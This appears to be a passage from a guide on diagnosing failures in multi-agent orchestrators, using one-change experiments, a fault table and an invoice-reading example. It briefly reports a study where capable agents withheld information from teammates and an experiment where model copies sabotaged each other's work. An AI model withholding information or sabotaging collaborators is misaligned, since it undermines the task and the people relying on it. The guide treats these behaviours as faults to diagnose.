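An experiment that changes one part of the system can show why a group of agents performs poorly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers replaced one side of the agents' communication with a program to distinguish agents that couldn't do the task from agents that withheld information. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of the less capable agents, while small rewards for sharing helped the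 uncooperative ones.

The same approach works for an orchestrator. The builder takes a set of failed jobs with known answers, changes one part and reruns the jobs.

| What the builder changes | Likely fault if results improve |
|---|---|
| Another agent does the same subtask with the same instruction and context | Choice of agent |
| The same agent also receives the original documents | Information lost at a handover |
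| A person divides the job, but the same agents do the work | Task splitting |
| The known answers decide which results to accept or retry | Checking |

If a task is split into incompatible instructions, replacing the agents with more capable ones won't fix the problem. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested began sabotaging each other's work.

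### Signs that the choice of agent is at fault

The clearest sign that a subtask should go to a different agent is that the other agent repeatedly succeeds on it with nothing else changed. A single success is weak evidence, because the first agent might also have succeeded on a second attempt, so the builder should rerun both. Suppose agent A failed on 20 invoices. If A reads 5 of them correctly on a second attempt and agent C reads 15, only the difference of 10 is evidence for switching to C, because retrying A also fixed 5.

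Another sign is a pattern in the failures. If A fails mostly on printed tables while C reads the same kind of table well, the orchestrator is probably using the wrong record or giving the right one too little weight. If every agent fails on these tables, a better ranking won't help, and the builder should look at the scans, the instruction or the way the job was split. The builder should also run some of the invoices A read correctly through C, since C might fix A's failures but make mistakes on those.

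If C does better overall, the saved shortlist shows which step to fix. If C was missing, the search has to keep more candidates or use better descriptions. If C was on the list but A ranked higher, the scoring needs correcting. If C ranked first but the orchestrator still called A, the final decision was at fault, perhaps because the language model did not follow the ranking.
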